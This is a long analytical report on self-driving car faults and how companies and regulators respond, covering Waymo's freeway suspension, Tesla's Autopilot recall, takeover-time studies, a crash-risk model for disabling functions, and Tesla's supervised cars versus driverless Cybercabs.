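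Waymo might have considered a restriction between these extremes, such as keeping cars off freeways at night, when crews do much of their work, or allowing only stretches that a company vehicle had checked within the past hour. Either would have preserved more trips than a full suspension. But a night limit fails when a crew works in daylight, and a stretch can close minutes after a check. The three entries came just after a restriction that depended on predictions, so Waymo had good reason not to try another.

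### What passengers lost

Most of Waymo's service continued. Its cars were still making more than half a million trips a week on surface streets, CBS News reported, and the Los Angeles Times put the number of robotaxis in Los Angeles alone at more than 1,000. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted freeway service in only five of 13 operating areas, so passengers in the other eight should have noticed no change. (Potter counts 15 areas in total.)

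In the five areas with freeway service, how much longer a ride takes without freeways depends on the trip. A two-mile ride across San Francisco may never have used one. Slade's trip from San Mateo is about 20 miles, which would take 20 minutes on the freeway at 60 mph but 48 minutes on surface streets at an average of 25 mph. The car would also be busy for more than twice as long, leaving fewer cars for other passengers.

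Engadget noted that losing freeways in California could affect the routes available, the length of rides and the cost compared with Uber or Lyft. Some trips may disappear. Focal News' *California DMV Suspends Waymo Freeway Service* (2026) reported that the order also blocked trips to San Francisco's airport. Waymo has not published how many trips it lost, and the number can't be worked out from the weekly total for surface streets.

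The suspension could also make travel less safe. Like the pause that Austin's schools requested, it will lead some passengers to ride with human drivers instead. Others will spend longer on streets with junctions, cyclists and people crossing, and such streets are generally more dangerous per mile than freeways. These effects are hard to estimate without knowing how many passengers switched, but they are a reason to lift a broad restriction once there is good evidence that the repair works.

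Waymo can still collect that evidence, because Kelety reports that it continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The specialists do have to take over if the system heads for a row of cones, but they are employees who know what fault to look for. Waymo can also choose routes with lane closures, so a few dozen test cars could encounter more closures in a month than they would in a much longer period of ordinary service.

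### Several cars at one site

The entries tended to come in groups, with five in Phoenix on 19 April, seven in the Bay Area on 18 May and three at one site near Burlingame. NHTSA does not specify in its report whether the Phoenix or Bay Area cars were all at one site.

Three failures at one closure are unlikely to be a coincidence. Suppose the fleet met 1,000 closures in five weeks, ten cars passed each one, and eight of the 10,000 passes ended in a closed lane. If the failures were independent, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 closures would have three failures would be about one in 16,000. A feature of the site, such as a wide gap between cones or a sign that faced the wrong way, is far more likely to have caused the same error each time. The company's routing may also have sent one car after another down the same road.

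The first failure is therefore useful if the company can act on it before the next car arrives. A car that detects a closed lane could send the closure's location, the direction of travel and the time to the company's computers, which would remove that stretch from every other car's route. Remote staff could check the camera images. Cars in the open lanes could later report that the cones were gone.

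How well this works depends on which cars send the warning. In the simplest version, a car reports a closure when it recognises one correctly. Suppose 20 cars approach the same closure one at a time, and each report reaches the others immediately:

| Chance that each car misses the closure | Expected entries without sharing | Expected entries with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 1.0 |
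| 90% | 18.0 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 19.8 | 18.0 |

Sharing detected closures between cars nearly eliminates entries into closed lanes at moderately difficult sites, because one of the first cars to arrive will recognise the closure and warn the rest. Sharing helps least where almost every car fails to recognise the closure, which is a real possibility when the cars run the same software.

Cars that have already gone in would provide a better signal for those sites. The June software was designed to detect when a car might be inside a construction zone, so it could also warn the other cars. If four in five cars detected the zone from inside, an average of 1.25 cars would enter before the others were warned, even if every car missed the cones at the entrance. A call from the police or a passenger could also trigger the warning, though more slowly.

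The usefulness of a shared warning depends heavily on how quickly it takes effect. If cars arrive every two minutes and the warning takes five, two or three more will enter first. Engadget's later article, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, describes the three Burlingame entries as separate incidents, while Kelety treats them as one. A shared warning could have prevented two of the entries if they were an hour apart, but it would probably have come too late if the cars were following one another.

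In its June remedy, Waymo described better identification of planned construction zones and more remote assistance, but did not say whether, when one car detected a closed lane, the others would avoid it. Waymo may already share such information among its cars in some form. If so, the warnings came too late or not at all for at least some of these cars.

A shared warning can also be wrong. If one car mistakes cones stacked on the shoulder for a closure, the whole fleet may avoid an open road until somebody checks the warning or it expires. Some passengers would have a longer ride. But ignoring a correct warning could kill a road worker, so the company should close the lane to its cars first and check the images afterwards.

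## Handing control back to drivers: the Autopilot recall and takeover experiments

Waymo could rule out freeways before a trip began, so no passenger had to drive. Removing a function from a supervised car means the driver has to do more. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla left Autopilot on in all of them and added warnings and checks on the driver.

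### The crashes behind the recall

Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla conceded in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to a recall on 5 December after seven weeks of meetings.

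NHTSA had opened its investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. It set aside about half, mostly because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault or Autopilot had been off. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

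| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 |
| The car lost grip on a wet or slippery road and left it | 145 |
| The driver cancelled Autosteer by accident and the car left the road | 111 |

Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, all of them in the first group, and 14 people died.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In a March 2023 crash in North Carolina, a Model Y at highway speed seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that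 an attentive driver would have seen both the bus and the child.

These figures cover only crashes. They leave out drivers who looked up in time, so nobody can use them to calculate how often supervision fails. But many of the drivers who crashed had satisfied Tesla's monitoring, which at that time relied mainly on small movements of the steering wheel that a driver could make without watching the road.

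In the third group of crashes, drivers pushed the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer without knowing they had taken over the steering. Cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

NHTSA found that other makers' systems handled drivers' steering adjustments better. They suspended lane centring and then resumed it automatically, while Autopilot resisted the adjustment and then switched its steering off. The agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that would operate almost anywhere.

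### What Tesla changed

Tesla began sending out the remedy on or around 12 December. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, breaks it down into five parts:

1. Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, an accidental override also cancelled cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably.
2. The car demanded more attention when it approached traffic lights or stop signs away from highways.
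3. It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on.
4. Drivers lost Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera.
5. In the Model 3 and Model Y, the attention warning became larger and moved higher up the screen.

The fourth change does withdraw the function, but only from drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings. The drawback is that each forced shutdown returns control to a driver who, according to the system's monitoring, has not been paying attention.

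The first change addressed the 111 crashes after accidental overrides, but owners of cars already on the road had to find it in a menu and switch it on. Drivers who didn't know about the problem had little reason to look for it. Drivers could also switch it off again, even while driving. Tesla could have made it the default.

### Whether it worked

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a query into the remedy. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three types in cars that already had the new software. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override. None caused a reported injury.

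Twenty crashes in four and a half months is four or five a month. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. The two figures aren't comparable, because the later count was preliminary and covered only cars with the remedy, many of which had received it partway through the period. NHTSA also had no figures for how far the cars had driven on Autopilot, and it was asking Tesla for them.

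The crash rate would be hard to measure even with the distances driven. Tesla mostly learns of a crash automatically when an airbag or similar device deploys, and only 18% of police-recorded crashes involve an airbag deploying. NHTSA found crashes on Autopilot that the cars had never reported to Tesla.

NHTSA's own tests give more direct evidence about one part of the remedy. With the cabin camera covered, engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. NHTSA also noticed that Tesla had since altered the third part of the remedy, the closer monitoring after a driver switches Autopilot on.

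Tesla had meanwhile released two updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and one to reduce collisions in high-speed turn lanes. NHTSA asked why the recall didn't include them. These updates changed how the car drove, whereas the five recall items mostly changed how it supervised the driver. For a car that skids on wet bends, changing how it drives seems more useful, because even an attentive driver has very little time to respond.

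The software reached most cars fairly quickly and the rest very slowly. In NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), the number of cars still without the remedy fell from 209,254 in the first report, dated 1 May 2024, to 23,728 in January 2026.

RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a third-party copy of the agency's list, shows the query as open. The copy appears to date from March 2026 or later, because it marks as closed an investigation into poor visibility that NHTSA moved to a more serious stage that month. The query had apparently been open for almost two years by then, and the agency does not appear to have published a conclusion since.

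In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois asked the government to act on drivers who sleep in moving Teslas. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that he cited 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026. The videos suggest that at least a few people have found ways around the checks on driver attention, though some drivers may have been pretending, and the videos can't show how common sleeping at the wheel is.

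### Leaving Autopilot on, or limiting it to highways

NHTSA described the defect as a mismatch between weak supervision and permissive operation. Tesla chose to strengthen the supervision, but it could also have made Autopilot less permissive by disabling it on roads it wasn't designed for.

There is a reasonable case for Tesla's choice. Most drivers who use Autopilot never have one of these crashes, and without it they would lose help with steering and keeping their distance on long drives. If drivers are safer with the system than without it, removing it would cause more crashes than it prevented. Tesla has long argued that they are. A 2026 letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office mentions a claim of "85% less crashes" for Tesla's more advanced system, based on a revised method of counting.

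Such a figure only weakly supports keeping Autopilot on everywhere. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per kilometre than city streets whoever is driving. They also tend to take over when conditions get difficult, so the hardest kilometres count as manual driving. A fair comparison would match the type of road, the weather and the age of the car, and would include crashes too mild to set off an airbag.

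Tesla's recall report supports the case for a limit. It describes Autosteer as intended for controlled-access highways (those with ramps and no crossing traffic), unless it is working with the separate city-streets function. In a fatal crash in July 2023, a Model Y on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. Limiting Autopilot to controlled-access highways would have kept it off that road, which had cross traffic, provided the car's map classified the road correctly.

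In 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and other makers to restrict Level 2 systems such as Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla replied that such limits did not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is safe to use them. This fits SAE International's levels of driving automation, under which the driver of a supervised car is always responsible. But it relies on drivers to judge the system's limits, and NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

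Tesla could probably have imposed the limit without new sensors. The remedy added extra checks when the car was outside controlled-access highways, so the software must already have been able to recognise them somehow. A limit would also have caused many more takeovers, because every driver leaving a highway would have had to resume steering. Those takeovers would have happened at ramps, which the car can find on its map in plenty of time to warn the driver. Tesla would have needed to avoid switching off the steering while leaving cruise control on, as happened in the accidental overrides.

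This evidence seems to support disabling Autopilot on roads with cross traffic more than leaving it on with stricter warnings. The evidence for disabling it on highways is much weaker. The drawbacks of disabling it on either kind of road depend partly on how well drivers take over.

### How long a takeover takes

In a takeover, the driver notices a warning, looks at the road, puts hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, makes a first steering or braking movement, and finally drives steadily. Most experiments measure "takeover time", which runs from the warning to the driver's first intervention. Drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they know what is in the next lane.

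*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, most of them in simulators. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers or set of conditions. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Drivers took over sooner in urgent situations, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the warning used sound or vibration as well as the screen. They took longer when they had been holding a phone or tablet or looking at something other than the road. Groups with longer average takeover times also varied more, so a company can't expect to cover nearly everyone by adding a second to the mean.

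A short takeover time isn't necessarily a good one, because a driver who looks up to find a stopped truck ahead has to grab the wheel quickly. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied takeovers without that urgency. Their 26 participants rode at 70 mph on a simulated motorway, and the car occasionally prompted them to resume control when nothing was wrong. Each person did one drive while watching the road and one while reading.

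| Before the request, the driver was | Median time to resume control | Range | Distance at 70 mph in the median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 4.6 s | 2.0–25.7 s | 143 m |
| Reading | 6.1 s | 3.2–21.0 s | 190 m |

The slowest driver would have covered about 800 metres. That driver may have been able to respond faster, because people with no reason to hurry may finish a sentence or check their mirrors first. A guaranteed ten-second warning, which one international regulation requires in some Level 3 cars, would have been long enough for most of these participants but not all.

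Drivers can take much longer to regain steady control. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues switched off the automation in a simulator either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for some time. Drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane, during which a car at 70 mph travels more than a kilometre. Their eye movements and steering settled better when the switch came at a predictable time.

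In *Driving Performance After Self-Regulated Control Transitions in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found a milder effect when drivers chose when to take over. In the 20 seconds after resuming control, drivers kept their lane position almost as well as in ordinary manual driving, although their steering was more variable. Reading beforehand made no significant difference. The two laboratories used different tasks and measurements, but the contrast is consistent with the idea that much of the danger comes from being rushed.

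### From the simulator to the road

People may behave differently in real cars than in simulators, where crashes are harmless and participants know that something will probably happen within the hour. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) compared the simulator results with those of 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S on a public motorway. The drivers on the motorway generally resumed control sooner, but the times in the two settings were strongly correlated. Simulators may therefore be better for identifying which conditions slow people down than for predicting exact takeover times. Neither group had months of experience with the same system in their own cars.

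The crash records show drivers in that position, and many responded much later than the experiments would suggest. In the 59 frontal crashes where the hazard was visible for five seconds or more, an average participant in Zhang and colleagues' studies would have had time to react. But those participants usually got a warning. Drivers of supervised cars have to notice some hazards without one, and a driver who isn't watching the road can miss a hazard in plain view.

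Warnings are also least reliable when the system doesn't detect its own failure. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that in March 2026 NHTSA was examining nine crashes in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving did not alert drivers quickly enough in fog and other poor conditions. The cameras had not detected the hazards. Tesla told the agency that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes.

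Long use can change how people respond to warnings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, reported in 2024 on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for several weeks. Over about 12,000 miles they triggered nearly 3,900 attention warnings, and all but 16 ended before the car issued a stronger one. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds. But as they got used to the system, they took their hands off the wheel again sooner after each warning. They had learned how to satisfy the system, and anyone judging it by warning counts would mistake that for success.

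### Losing the habit of driving

A person who has let a car do most of the driving for a year may also have become worse at it. Airline pilots are a useful comparison because autopilots have done most of their flying for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots could still handle the aircraft and scan their instruments well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

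If drivers follow the same pattern, they will still be able to steer and brake after a long break but will be slower to anticipate a cyclist or notice traffic stopping two cars ahead. This loss would barely affect measured takeover times but would lead to extra crashes over the following weeks of manual driving.

The comparison between pilots and drivers is imperfect. Pilots train regularly in simulators, while most motorists never take another lesson after passing their test, so drivers may lose more skill. But many people who use Autopilot on highways still drive themselves in town every day. The risk would be greatest for someone who learned to drive with an automated system and has little experience of driving without one.

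### Withdrawing the function while the car is parked

A company that disables a function because of a known fault can usually choose when the driver finds out, which isn't possible when a car suddenly can't detect the road.

If the company switches the function off in every car at once, some drivers will have to take over in traffic while reading a message or reaching into the back seat. If 1.74 million people subscribe to a system and each uses it for 40 minutes a day, about 48,000 cars are driving themselves at an average moment, and more at rush hour. The company can avoid these takeovers by waiting until each car is parked, so that drivers start the next trip with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

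Drivers still have to know that the function has been disabled. When Tesla switched off emergency braking in October 2021, some owners discovered it only by looking through the menus. With steering, a driver could press the usual control and relax, assuming that the car is steering when it is not. A message before the trip helps, and so does a clear alert that the function won't start when the driver tries to use it. Autosteer already gives visual and audible alerts when it is unavailable.

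For a driver already on a long trip, the company can give notice during the drive. The car might announce that the function will end in ten minutes and suggest a rest area, then count down with sound as well as text. The driver can take over on a straight, quiet stretch, which is close to the unhurried conditions Eriksson and Stanton studied. This doesn't help a driver who is asleep. A supervised car also needs a safe response if nobody takes the wheel, such as slowing with its hazard lights on. (Driverless cars have no driver to warn at all.)

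Waiting also has a drawback, because the fault stays active until the car parks. That will usually be within an hour or two if the company can send the change immediately. If owners have to install an update, the wait can last months, as it did for the slowest cars in the Autopilot recall.

Good timing and notice can remove most of the danger of the takeover, but they don't make the manual driving afterwards any safer. A commuter who gets a message on Sunday evening still has to drive to work on Monday, possibly for the first time in months.

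### Comparing the risks

A simple calculation can show when it is worth switching everything off. Let *m* be the risk per kilometre of manual driving and *a* the risk per kilometre of automated driving without the fault. The fault adds a further risk *b* per kilometre, averaged over all automated driving. The cars would drive *D* kilometres on the system before engineers could fix it. If switching it off causes *N* takeovers during drives, each with a risk *c*, the extra harm is

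switching off = (*m* − *a*)*D* + *cN*

leaving the fault in = *bD*

Both are measured against automated driving without the fault. For a supervised car, *a* includes crashes that happen because the driver wasn't paying attention.

The following numbers are invented. Each of the fleet's two million cars drives 25 kilometres a day on the system, and a fix will take 20 days, so *D* is one billion kilometres. Manual driving causes 1.0 injury crashes per million kilometres and automated driving 0.8. The fault adds 0.1 to the automated rate. An immediate shutdown forces 100,000 drivers to take over on the road, and one takeover in 10,000 ends in an injury crash.

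Switching the system off would cause 210 extra crashes, 200 from manual driving and 10 from takeovers. Leaving the fault in would cause 100. Waiting until the cars are parked to switch it off would avoid the 10 takeover crashes but still cause the other 200, ignoring the effect of the short delay. In this example, the company should keep the system on despite the known fault.

The answer changes if the fault is worse. Switching off becomes the better choice when

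*b* > (*m* − *a*) + *cN*/*D*

which is 0.21 crashes per million kilometres here, or about twice the assumed value. The takeover term matters more when a fix is close. If engineers needed only one day, an immediate shutdown would cause 20 extra crashes, half of them from takeovers, against 5 from leaving the fault in.

An immediate shutdown is rarely better than waiting for cars to park. For a driver with 20 kilometres left, a sudden takeover adds as much risk as an extra 5 crashes per million kilometres over the rest of the trip. To justify an immediate shutdown, the fault would have to add more than 5.2 crashes per million kilometres, which is over six times the system's normal risk. A fault that steers cars into oncoming traffic might add that much, but a tendency to roll through stop signs would not.

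An operating restriction disables the system for only a share *p* of the driving. If that share contains a fraction *q* of the fault's risk, the extra harm is

restriction = *p*(*m* − *a*)*D* + *c*′*N*′ + (1 − *q*)*bD*

where *N*′ is the number of takeovers at the edge of the restricted area and *c*′ is the risk of each. Suppose the restriction covers 5% of driving and 80% of the fault's risk. It causes 10 extra crashes from manual driving and leaves 20 from the fault. Each car meets the edge once every four days, which makes 10 million takeovers, but drivers get ample warning and only one in a million ends in an injury crash. That adds 10, for a total of 40.

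If manual driving is safer than the system, switching off prevents crashes even apart from the fault. Exchanging the values of *m* and *a* gives the right-hand column:

| Response | Extra injury crashes if automated driving is safer | Extra injury crashes if manual driving is safer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the fault in | 100 | 100 |
| Switch off immediately | 210 | −190 |
| Switch off while parked | 200 | −200 |
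| Restrict 5% of driving | 40 | 20 |

Switching off is the worst response in the left-hand column and the best in the right-hand column, although the fault is the same. If the right-hand column were true, the system should have been off before anyone found the fault. If long reliance on the system had eroded drivers' skill and raised the risk of manual driving from 1.0 to 1.1, switching off while parked would cause 300 extra crashes in the left-hand column instead of 200.

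Because of gaps in the crash data, nobody outside Tesla can say with confidence which column applies to Autopilot. The restriction is better than leaving the fault in place in both columns, which makes it attractive when the evidence is this poor. But it has to cover the right roads. In the left-hand column, a restriction that covered less than 20% of the fault's risk would be worse than none, because the resulting takeovers and manual driving would add more risk than it removed.

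The averages *m* and *a* can also hide large differences between roads. Autopilot may be safer than a human alone on a motorway but more dangerous on a rural highway where trucks turn across its path. If manual control led to 0.5 fewer crashes per million kilometres on the restricted 5% of driving, the restriction would prevent 25 crashes there instead of causing 10, and the total in the left-hand column would fall from 40 to 5.

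## Tesla's supervised cars and driverless taxis

A driver who has to take over from Autopilot can use the steering wheel. Since September 2026, Tesla has also run taxis that have no steering wheel, using software related to the system it sells to customers. The same fault could therefore appear in cars whose drivers can correct it and in cars where nobody can.

### The two fleets in December 2026

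Tesla had 1.74 million active Full Self-Driving subscriptions at the end of September, up from 1.04 million a year earlier, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026) reports that customers can use the system in about 20 markets, and that Tesla began sending it to cars in mainland China on 4 December. The driver has to watch the road in all of these cars.

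The taxis serve eight cities in Texas and Florida, 刘 (2026) reported in *特斯拉股东大会划重点* after Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December. Cybercabs were operating in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to add Miami that month. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, found that Tesla had registered 285 of them on 26 November alone. Adding the 734 Model Ys that Tesla Mag had counted on the state's register a day earlier to the 1,107 Cybercabs gives about 1,840 registered taxis in Texas.

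Far fewer than 1,107 Cybercabs may be in service, because riders had logged only 518 of them. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) pointed out that the register doesn't record where a taxi operates, how many trips it makes or whether a safety employee is on board. Tesla Mag also reported that the taxis had driven nearly two million miles without a supervisor by the end of September, eight times the total three months earlier.

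Tesla does not yet let any customer's car drive unsupervised. In April 2026 Musk said it would "probably" do so by the end of the year. In October Ashok Elluswamy said the first customer cars could join the taxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027. The first customer cars to drive unsupervised may be the few Cybercabs that Tesla plans to sell to private buyers in December.

In October 2025 Tesla said that the taxi and customer versions of its software had largely the same architecture, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). But Notebookcheck reported in early 2026 that the taxis ran on a closed branch, a version that engineers maintain separately. A fix to the customer version would not reach the taxis until engineers had copied it over and tested it there.

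### Red lights and wrong-way driving

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by an estimated 2,882,566 cars that had been equipped with Full Self-Driving. It had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. NHTSA grouped most of them by behaviour:

| Behaviour | Drivers' complaints | Crash reports filed under a federal order | Media reports |
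|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light, or not staying stopped at one | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or heading the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some reports involved more than one behaviour. All six red-light crashes were collisions with other vehicles in the junction, and four injured people. In at least some incidents, the car stopped completely, then drove into the junction while the light was still red.

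By December 2025 the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. Complaints were up from 44 eight weeks earlier. Ott understated this increase by comparing the 62 complaints with all 58 reports from October, 14 of which were crash and media reports. News of the investigation may have prompted some of the complaints, so the increase doesn't show that the cars were getting worse.

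NHTSA's central question is whether drivers had a fair chance to intervene. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2025) asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and for Tesla's assessment of whether an attentive driver could have prevented it. The agency also asked which hardware could receive each software change and, if Tesla did not plan a recall, why not.

Tesla made no immediate comment on the investigation but updated its software that week, according to a Xinhua report in 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Tesla has long argued that it tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer the letter, five weeks later than the original deadline.

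The investigation does not appear to have led to an upgrade or a recall by early December 2026. UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition* mentioned it in October without reporting either. (The investigation that NHTSA upgraded in March 2026 was the separate one into poor visibility, which covers 3.2 million cars.)

### The Cybercab investigation

NHTSA opened another investigation, AQ26002, on 3 September 2026, the day the first Cybercabs entered commercial service in Austin. It covers about 1,000 Cybercabs and alleges no driving fault. NHTSA (2026) is examining how Tesla certified that a car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors meets federal safety standards, and how far the certification relied on Tesla's decision that some standards did not apply.

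US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. A car that doesn't meet the standards needs an exemption, and NHTSA can allow a maker up to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, has said this limit would not apply to the Cybercab. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* quotes Michael Brooks, executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, who saw no reasonable interpretation of the standards under which the Cybercab could comply.

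If NHTSA agreed with Brooks, Tesla could not add the Cybercab's missing steering wheel, pedals and mirrors through an over-the-air update. It might need an exemption or new hardware, and Cybercabs could be off the road in the meantime. Tesla's Model Y taxis still have these parts, so they should be able to keep running.

A third case does concern how the taxis drive. On 9 October NHTSA (2026) began considering a petition alleging that they speed in active school zones. The case involves four reports and no crashes. According to UA.News, a decision is due by about 21 January 2027.

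The petition covers only the taxis, while PE25012 concerns the versions Tesla sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or Beta. If the software in both fleets has the same fault, the fault may remain in one fleet even after a finding about the other.

### A red light in a supervised car

Suppose a new release sometimes fails to stop for a red light. A car approaching at 50 km/h would normally begin to brake gently about 48 metres from the line, so the driver has no reason to worry before then. If the driver needs one second to press the pedal and the car can brake at 8 m/s², the driver must notice the mistake by about 26 metres from the line to stop in time. The car covers the 22 metres between those points in 1.6 seconds, which is all the time the driver has to notice.

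An attentive driver may manage this, but trusting the car makes it harder. Someone who has watched the system stop correctly a thousand times will probably wait a moment to see whether it is just braking late. Some drivers who complained to NHTSA said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do.

If a stopped car moves off at 2 m/s², a driver who brakes within 1.5 seconds can stop it about three metres past the line, short of most cross traffic but perhaps on the pedestrian crossing. If the driver is looking at a phone for the first four seconds, the car will be 16 metres into the junction and travelling at 29 km/h when they look up. Drivers are probably more likely to look away when stopped at a red light.

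Some drivers miss such mistakes. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reported that a Model 3 killed Stephen Field, 82, in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and that Tesla's data confirmed the car's driver assistance was on. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but they had not confirmed that the system was on.

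Tesla could disable the faulty function in supervised cars and have drivers handle junctions with traffic lights. However, if each of the 1.74 million subscribers passed ten sets of lights a day, drivers would have to take over 17.4 million times a day. It would be better to limit the system to freeways until the repair was ready, because drivers would then take over once at the exit ramp and drive normally in town.

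### The same red light in a taxi

A taxi with the same fault has no driver to press the brake. Sözcü's *Otomotiv devi fabrikalarında seri üretime geçiyor* (2026) reports that Musk said at the shareholder meeting that remote operators currently control a Cybercab that gets stuck. They can help a stationary car, but they could hardly notice and correct a missed red light in 1.6 seconds over a mobile network.

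Tesla therefore has to repair the behaviour, route the taxis away from the danger or stop them. Rerouting works when the fault affects only a few junctions, as may have happened in Joppa, Maryland. If the fault could occur at any traffic light, almost no useful route through a city would avoid it, so the taxis would have to stop running.

The same measure can have quite different effects in the two fleets:

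| Measure | Supervised car | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Warn before a junction | Gives an attentive driver more time to brake | Has no effect on the car's driving |
| Ask for confirmation before moving off | The driver checks the light and answers | Remote staff have to answer while traffic waits |
| Avoid one junction | The owner takes a detour or drives through by hand | Tesla changes the route and the ride takes longer |
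| Wait when the signal is unclear | The driver presses the accelerator if the light is green | The car may block the lane until the software or remote staff decide |
| Switch the function off | The driver handles the junction | The taxi cannot carry passengers |

A better warning could improve a customer's car. NHTSA included inadequate warnings in the alleged defect, so Tesla could address part of it without changing how the cars respond to red lights. If Tesla added only the better warning to its driverless taxis, they would run as many red lights as before, because they have no driver to warn.

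Asking for confirmation would also be easier in supervised cars than in driverless taxis. If 1,000 taxis each met 15 sets of lights an hour and every answer took ten seconds, about 42 remote staff would be busy all the time. Tesla could probably afford the staff, but the taxis would hold up traffic at every light. A wrong answer could also cause the mistake the check was meant to prevent, as it did when a Waymo agent failed to recognise a school bus.

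Extra caution suits driverless taxis better than supervised cars. If a taxi waits ten seconds too long at a green light, it delays its passenger and people behind may sound their horns. If a supervised car does this every day, its driver may get used to pressing the accelerator whenever it hesitates, and may one day override a correct stop. Engineers would therefore need to tune the two versions differently even if both had the same fault.

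Private Cybercabs will have the disadvantages of both fleets, because Tesla can't keep them at a depot and their owners can't drive them by hand. Tesla already offers taxi rides to some Austin customers whose cars are in for service, Teslarati reported, but those rides won't be available if the same fault has stopped the taxis. Ordinary customer cars will become more like private Cybercabs if Tesla allows unsupervised driving in 2027, because the person behind the steering wheel may be asleep.

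### Several versions at once

Teslas run several versions of Full Self-Driving at once, so repairing the software in one car does not repair them all. Version 15 began to reach North American cars on 21 November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), and Tesla planned a wider release in December. DonanımHaber's *Tesla’dan FSD için heyecanlandıran açıklama* (2026) reported that Tesla was sending out version 14.3 in Europe. The first cars in China received two other builds, and the system there could not drive through expressway toll gates.

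Drivers in Europe could let the car exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. In November the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a reduction to 10%, with the margin resetting to zero each time the car starts. Tesla can therefore restrict one behaviour in some countries without withdrawing the system. But Tesla had asked RDW to approve the change, so a fix in Europe may need a regulator's approval before cars can download it.

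Older computers are a harder problem. Tesla stopped making its third-generation driving computer, Hardware 3, in January 2024, but many cars still have it. Musk said at the shareholder meeting that it has about one-eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of its successor, AI4. The computer has to read the neural network's weights from memory repeatedly while the car drives, so with less bandwidth, the older cars need a smaller network or one that makes decisions less often.

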